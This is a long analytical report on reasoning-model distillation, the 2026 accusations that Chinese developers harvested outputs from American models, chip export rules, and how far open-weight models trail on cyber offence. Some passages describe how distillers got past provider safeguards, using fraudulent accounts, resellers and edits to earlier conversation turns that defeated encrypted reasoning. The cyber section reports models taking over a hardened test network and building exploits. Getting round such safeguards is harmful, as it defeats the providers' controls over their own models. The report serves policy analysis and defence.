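| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
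|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's outputs | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's outputs | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained with RL | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation beat RL by nearly 26 points on AIME and 17 on programming, and it probably took much less compute. If the RL run had the same number of rollouts per step as R1-Zero, and they averaged 10,000 tokens, it took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, eight or nine times as much as one pass over the 800,000 samples. This comparison leaves out the compute used to create R1 itself. The RL recipe dates from early 2025, and a better one might narrow the gap. DeepSeek expected RL after distillation to improve the students substantially, so a developer can use both.

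In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models answer them. They then picked 1,000 of them that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

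On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original Qwen model solved 8 and the fine-tuned one solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the team extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The teacher solved 18. With only 30 problems, a difference of one means little.

The team took more from the teacher than the 1,000 examples suggest, because it selected them from a pool of 59,000. Training on sets chosen at random, or only for variety or length, gave AIME results about 30% worse on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000.

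Only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct, so the student was mostly learning how to work through a problem. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. If so, this kind of distillation depends on the base model at least as much as RL does. The teacher matters too. A later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), and Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1.1 performed better.

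### Where students fall short

Distilled students tend to lack knowledge. The s1 model scored 12 points higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME but almost 14 points lower on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require more facts. DeepSeek's smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A larger base model helps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME but 3 points higher on GPQA. Distillation can't add a fact that is in neither the base model nor the worked answers.

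Sources disagree about how far the gains spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that a distiller captures general reasoning ability, which improves performance on tasks well outside the fields it targeted. Anthropic cites its own research for this but gives no figures, and it has an interest in making distillation look serious. Both views may be partly right, since a habit of checking one's work is useful in more fields than a fact about chemistry. Epoch AI warns that small distilled models do better on benchmarks than in general use, which suggests that test scores overstate the transfer.

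None of the six models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs beat R1 with one attempt per problem. With majority voting, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.7% on AIME, which is higher than R1's single-attempt score but no higher than R1's score with voting.

With a good checker, a student can become more reliable than its teacher. If a teacher solves a hard problem 20% of the time, 16 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 97% of the time. The checker picks out the correct solutions, the student trains only on those, and RL can then improve the student further. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a programming test, but nobody has independently confirmed this, according to the Russian news report *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026). Even if the claim is true, beating a teacher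 on one test is much easier than beating it overall. DeepSeek concluded that progress past the current limits might still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

### The accusations of 2026

Leading American developers generally forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month.

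In September, Anthropic's misuse report described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

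The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly collected conversations through intermediaries. Anthropic says the developers generally reached Claude through resellers that hid who the customer was.

These totals are hard to compare with DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, because an agent can take hundreds of exchanges to complete one task. Some exchanges also had uses other than giving a student model worked answers to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in RL, Z.ai had it write tasks and filter training data, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct programming environments. An RL task usually costs at least $200 to buy, whereas a model can write one for $3 if it uses 200,000 tokens at $15 per million. Access to a stronger model can therefore make a developer's RL cheaper, even if the developer's own model never imitates the stronger model's answers.

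On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies also claimed that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). DeepSeek's figure already excluded earlier research, so the agencies' claim is mainly another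 reason not to treat it as the full cost of the model.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, linking a core part of a July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. It also found related activity by more than 15,000 users, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on Astra in building their latest models.

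China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose article Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation, and that nobody has published logs or training data to prove the claims about Astra.

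Some analysts credit efficiency more than distillation. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had found ways to make attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, about ten times less complex to compute. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some people, including OpenAI executive Dean Ball, say distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI is among those accusing Chinese companies of distillation.

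Efficiency and distillation are compatible explanations. Cheaper attention reduces the cost of each training run, while distillation reduces the cost of the data and of finding out what works. R1-Zero, which learned through RL alone, is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need a teacher to produce strong reasoning. Its base model may still have picked up some reasoning from AI-written text in its pretraining data. DeepSeek partly addressed this by running RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so before such text was common. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version.

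None of this shows how much of the catch-up came from distillation. The number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried to distill a stronger model, but nobody outside these companies knows how much worse their models would have been without those exchanges.

### Defences, and where the demand went

Anthropic defends against distillation partly by identifying customers. It looks for networks of linked accounts, uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and can require users it suspects to prove who they are. It also makes Claude's outputs less useful for training. It shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version, and it has restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation, a method distillers had used to get around the encryption.

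Hiding a model's reasoning removes much of what made its worked answers valuable for training. If a model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning but shows only a 500-token summary, a student model has a twentieth as much text to learn from, and most of the false starts and corrections are gone. But a developer can still use the final answers as an answer key for its own RL, and can still ask the stronger model to write tasks and grade attempts.

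In October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new measures had cut data harvesting by about 90% to 99%. It can measure only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. If the same cut had applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained. That could still be enough for a good deal of fine-tuning, given how little data s1 needed.

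Defences also have drawbacks for ordinary users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards against distillation and against cyber and biological misuse. In June, Anthropic apologised for having made safeguards invisible to users, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

When one company has tightened its security, distillers have so far moved to others. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up on Fable and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. International Business Times UK cites reports that Anthropic's restrictions then sent Chinese developers to OpenAI. After OpenAI cracked down too, many turned to Google, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A follower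 therefore loses access to frontier outputs only if every leading developer protects its models well.

Followers show signs of slowing down anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that hidden reasoning is a problem for DeepSeek, and that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But it also reports that Z.ai delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. The US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time as developers tightened their defences, so we can't tell from the slowdown which mattered more.

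### What distillation means for a newcomer

If distillation explains much of the catch-up, a newcomer's success with an open base depends on someone, though not necessarily the newcomer, keeping access to frontier models. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released around the time Anthropic accused the company of 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If some of those exchanges were used to train K2.5, Cursor benefited indirectly from Anthropic's training, and its success is weaker evidence that an open base and plenty of RL are enough.

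A newcomer that loses access to closed models can still learn from open ones. Developers widely accept this, and s1 did it when it switched from Gemini to R1. An open teacher can bring a weak base model close to the best open models at low cost, but going further takes RL, which requires tasks, checkers and chips.

Distillers are also limited to learning from models they can query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If leading developers keep their strongest models private for longer, distillers will learn from models already behind the frontier.

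## Which countries could produce frontier weights this way

Cursor bought, rented or downloaded everything it needed to build a near-frontier coding model, and no government blocked it. A country that wants to do the same through a state laboratory or a local company needs the same inputs, some of which other governments and companies can refuse to supply.

### The inputs and who controls them

| Input | How to get it | Who can refuse it |
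|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Download | The developer, until it publishes them |
| Chips for RL | Rent or buy | Chip makers, cloud companies and the US government |
| Tasks, checkers and environments | Buy, or build with the help of a stronger model | Suppliers, and the owner of the stronger model |
| Experienced staff | Hire or train | The staff, who may prefer to work elsewhere |
| Chips to run the model | Rent or buy | Chip makers, cloud companies and the US government |

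A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Licences may limit what users do with the weights, but a company would struggle to enforce a licence against a foreign state. Running one copy of even the largest open models takes few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fit on three of the eight-chip H200 servers described earlier.

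Most governments can afford the compute for training. Epoch AI estimates in its database that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the top of the range assumed earlier. If Cursor's statement about the base model's share is right, this figure narrows the estimate for Composer 2 to about $28 million to $97 million, or 9,700 to 34,000 H800s for two months.

Tasks and staff are harder to obtain than their prices suggest. Qian writes that China's industry for post-training data is at a very early stage compared with America's, and that Chinese developers still buy specialised data. A small team can be enough, since DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less compute to offer researchers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still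 there in 2025. Most other countries would find recruitment harder than China does because they have fewer engineers.

### How far behind China is

American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

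Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models separately. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, up from three months and about 7 points in its earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

The test favors open models. Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counts an open model as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the average lag to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, either of which could make the true gap larger.

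The following scores come from the same Epoch AI table, which rates the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Country | Weights | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
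| Kimi K2.5 | China | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | April 2026 | | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Closed | April 2026 | | 158.2 |

Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of it with about 120 times less compute. Even if the compute figure for Grok 4 is several times too high, a follower can evidently reach a given level with a small fraction of the compute the first developer used. Published methods and the outputs of stronger models both help. A country's stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to whether it can reach last year's frontier.

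US government tests suggest that China is further behind than Epoch AI estimated. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models. Two of its nine benchmarks used questions that developers had not seen, which may partly explain the larger estimate. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it was released, but was still behind the US frontier.

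Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and for a few weeks China seemed to have caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. The US lead had apparently gone from months to weeks, wrote Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

The gap depended heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On ECI, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on early results that suggested a score of about 155.5. K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

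All of these estimates measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A country that wants to match today's best model needs to know how long that will take. By extending each developer's trend, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April announcement. The same model of progress gave a backward-looking gap of about six months, so backward-looking estimates can understate how long catching up takes.

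The lag probably widened again in the autumn. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on ECI in September, more than 10 points above the estimate for K3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Mozilla put open models three to six months behind in September, but gives no source for its own figure of nine months. It also says an Epoch AI comparison showed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in intelligence, but the matching figure Epoch AI published in October covers only cyber abilities. The nine-month figure is therefore better read as a forecast, and its plausibility depends on how many chips Chinese developers can get.

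### Chips and the Chinese developers

Some of China's leading AI researchers doubted that the country would soon catch up with the US well before the rules tightened. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), said the gap with the US might actually be widening. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies devote a massive amount of compute to research on the next generation, whereas Alibaba used most of its compute to deliver existing products. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, called chip-manufacturing capacity the main bottleneck.

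Spending figures support developers' complaints about chips, although developers also have an interest in blaming export controls for weaker models. UBS analysts estimated that China's internet leaders together spent about $57 billion on capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. Kimi K3 appeared six months after these remarks and narrowed the gap for a time, so a shortage of chips did not stop Chinese developers from making a large step forward, though it may have limited how often they could do so.

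Chinese companies have several sources of chips. Domestic chips are improving, but DeepSeek found them unsuitable for some of its training and went back to Nvidia, according to Mint. Companies can also get smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 75,000 chips, more than twice the highest chip estimate for Composer 2.

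Renting chips abroad was the easiest route. In October 2023 the US barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity.

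### The rental rule of November 2026

BIS changed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November, which it says should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance on covered chips. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed, and linked data centres count together. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a company can't avoid the rule by having someone else use the chips to train a model for it.

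Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16-bit precision that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. On 750 chips as fast as the H800, the training runs DeepSeek reported for R1 would take eight days. The earlier example of 3 × 10^23 FLOP of RL would take 47 days, and DeepSeek-V3's whole training would take about five months. Composer 2 would take at least two years. A developer renting chips without a licence could therefore still do useful post-training, but could not keep up with the leading developers.

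Data centres that share a workload count as linked under the rule, and sites that generate rollouts for the same RL run would seem to fit that description. A Chinese company would therefore not get around the rule by renting 700 chips in each of several places and spreading rollouts across them, as Cursor does across clusters.

Press coverage has partly conflated two causes of delay at Z.ai. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the company's late releases to reduced access to chips. But the Reuters report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also points to safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and one person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards had contributed to the delay. The new rule "could" push the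 release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but the model was already late when the rule had been in force for only a week.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers overseas suppliers. According to Reuters' source, the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas access, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. The Business Times also cites a report by The Information that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The deal was worth more than the highest compute estimate for Composer 2. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

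A longer release cycle alone would widen the lag. Scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models improve by about 14 ECI points a year. If Moonshot released its next model six months later than planned, the frontier would rise by another 7 points, nearly doubling the average gap of early 2026. So a nine-month lag is plausible, at least just before each Chinese release, if Moonshot loses its access and no other Chinese developer takes its place.

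None of that is certain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and that BIS will decide case by case. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, which train on both Nvidia and domestic chips.

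Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also quotes, argues that defences against distillation mainly slow the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagships. Z.ai's releases partly fit this. In late November, with the much larger GLM-5.5 still unfinished, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. But RL on Composer's scale also needs thousands of chips, so a company that loses its rented capacity can't simply give up pretraining and continue with post-training.

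### Countries without a large pretraining programme

A country doesn't need an AI industry as large as China's to run one project of Composer's size. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the 9,700 to 34,000 H800s for such a project would need about 14 to 48 megawatts. Patel estimated 100 to 200 megawatts each for most leading Chinese developers. The chips are also a tiny part of world production. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, were equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

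Export rules divide the possible host countries more sharply than money or electricity does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes licence requirements for groups of countries that don't include France, Japan, South Korea or India, so companies there can generally buy advanced chips or rent them abroad. Much of the Middle East is in those groups, and shipments there need US approval. The new rule adds Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies based in the US.

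Shipping new chips to Southeast Asia has become harder, but the chips that served Chinese customers are still there. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than customers to use it. A Malaysian or Indonesian developer without Chinese owners can rent that capacity, because the limit on remote access applies only to companies tied to embargoed countries. On hardware alone, these countries may be better placed for a Composer-sized project than many richer ones.

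Russia, Iran and North Korea face the same limit as China, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which lists them among 22 embargoed countries. Their developers can download the same weights as anyone else. They can also lawfully rent enough compute to repeat the R1 runs, if a supplier is willing and no other sanction forbids it. A larger project would need smuggled chips, Chinese chips or a supplier that ignores the rule.

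A country may have the hardware but no project that uses it. Nobody involved in the small Indian-language project described earlier was trying to produce a near-frontier model, so the project isn't evidence for or against India's ability to produce one.

Training from scratch has not given smaller countries better general models. Falcon-40B, which the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scored 103.5 on the index, while GPT-4, released that March, scored 126. Mistral Medium 3, which France's Mistral AI released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, though with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model that Alibaba had released a week earlier, scored 139.4. A government interested only in general ability would have done better to start from the Chinese weights. Governments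 may still prefer a locally trained base model for legal or security reasons, or because they want engineers who know how to pretrain.

### Dependence on those who publish the bases

A country that starts from open weights depends on a few companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba's Qwen models have been a common base, but its larger Qwen 4 is available only through the company's servers, according to Tom's Hardware. The strongest open model in late 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, the developer most threatened by the American rental rule. Although the rule is aimed at China, it may therefore delay the next good base model for every other country too.

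American open models are only a partial alternative to Chinese ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, and the open model scored 9 points lower. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, matches Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on Artificial Analysis's index, but both score 20, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Google had not updated its open Gemma series since April. Washington was also debating whether to restrict Chinese open models inside the US, according to Chow. This would affect companies like Cursor more than foreign governments.

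If the supply of strong base models stopped, the existing weights would remain useful but fall behind the frontier. DeepSeek's models give some idea of how fast. Epoch AI's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is only about a quarter higher than for the original DeepSeek-V3, too small an increase to include a new pretraining run of the same size. In Epoch AI's US–China comparison, DeepSeek's score rose about 5 points, from 139.3 for R1 in January 2025 to 144.6 for V3.2 in December. Over nearly the same period, OpenAI's score rose 11 points, from 141.0 for o3-mini to 152.0 for GPT-5.2.

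DeepSeek kept improving a model of the same scale for almost a year, but went from about 2 points behind OpenAI to about 7. The ageing base may explain only part of the wider gap, because OpenAI also had far more chips and, according to SemiAnalysis, was reusing a base of its own until at least GPT-5. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but a country with a frozen base would probably keep making progress while falling further behind.

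### Last year's level and today's frontier

A government can match last year's best model without training anything. GPT-5 was the most capable model in the world when it came out in August 2025, scoring 150. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and any government with a suitable server could download it. If a national project starts from such a model and announces one "as good as GPT-5", it has shown much less than it seems to.

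Matching the best model available at the time is much harder. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after K2.6, and it scored 158.2, which was 6.6 points higher. Suppose a country had started to train K2.6 further that week and improved it as fast as DeepSeek improved its models between R1 and V3.2. It would have needed about a year to gain those 6.6 points, but within five months Astra had scored nearly 8 points higher than GPT-5.5. Other open models would also have improved faster than the country's model. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was about 4 points better than K2.6 when it was released three months later, so the country could have gained more than half of the 6.6 points by waiting for K3.

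This makes general post-training a poor investment for most countries as long as developers keep releasing new open base models every few months. A country that wants to lead in general ability has to pretrain a better base model than any published one, and so far only American companies have reached the frontier by pretraining their own. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has not seriously tried.

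The prospects are better in a single field. Cursor nearly matched the best closed models at programming within about four months of K2.5's release, although K2.5 was well below the frontier on the general index. A country with access to 10,000 or more good chips, a few dozen experienced engineers and a large supply of tasks that a program can check could plausibly do the same in another field. Its chances are much worse in fields where checking an answer requires an expert or a laboratory.

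## Whether post-training can make open weights dangerous

A country whose models trail the frontier in general ability can still have dangerous weights. An intelligence service that wants to break into a power company needs a model good enough to get past that company's defences, and the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't make the company safer.

### Fixed thresholds and a moving frontier

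The danger from a model depends more on whether it has crossed some fixed threshold, such as being able to take over a well-protected network without human help, than on how far it lags behind the leading models. A follower that always stays six months behind the leaders still crosses every threshold six months after they do.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened and built without a deliberate attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

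GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. With a six-month lag, an open model would pass the same test in about March 2027, and lags of four and seven months would give January and April. AISI's report came three months after the release, so with a six-month lag, defenders who first learned of the threshold from it would have only three months to prepare. The gap between open and leading models might look the same in March, because the leading models would have improved too, but anyone could then download a model with an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models of the previous summer, did not have. Price would not stop many people, since the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

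Passing this test is different from breaking into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Defenders can also raise the threshold while they wait. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Fixing these flaws leaves fewer for later open models to find, but only once users have installed the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox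 browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits (attacks that make use of a flaw) for six releases, and that each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

### How far open models trail on cyber

A program can usually check immediately whether an attack on a practice system worked, so cyber tasks suit RL about as well as mathematics and ordinary programming do. Followers will therefore probably make quick progress on them.

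In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with older closed ones. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Eighteen suited people with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners, and 8 suited experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

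AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few, and because a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

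In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI says most of these measure how well a model builds exploits. GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had reached 171. Epoch AI warns that some scores rest on only a few tests.

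| Estimate | Open model | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

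Epoch AI counted back from October, while AISI compared release dates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was only four or five months behind. After a model's release, the lag grows by a month every month until someone publishes a better open model.

General ability is an unreliable guide to cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than it was on cyber, while Kimi K3 was further behind on cyber. In July, K3 came close to the frontier on some general measures, but CAISI gave it 32% on ExploitBench in a joint British and American evaluation. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder reports. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 past flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. A government that judged the danger of open models by a general index would have overestimated the danger from K3 and underestimated the danger from GLM-5.2.

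### What larger token budgets change

Results on cyber tests depend heavily on how many tokens the model may use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long the tasks they complete would take human experts. With 2 million tokens per task, the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. A test with a small token budget can therefore miss that a model would cross a danger threshold if an attacker let it work longer.

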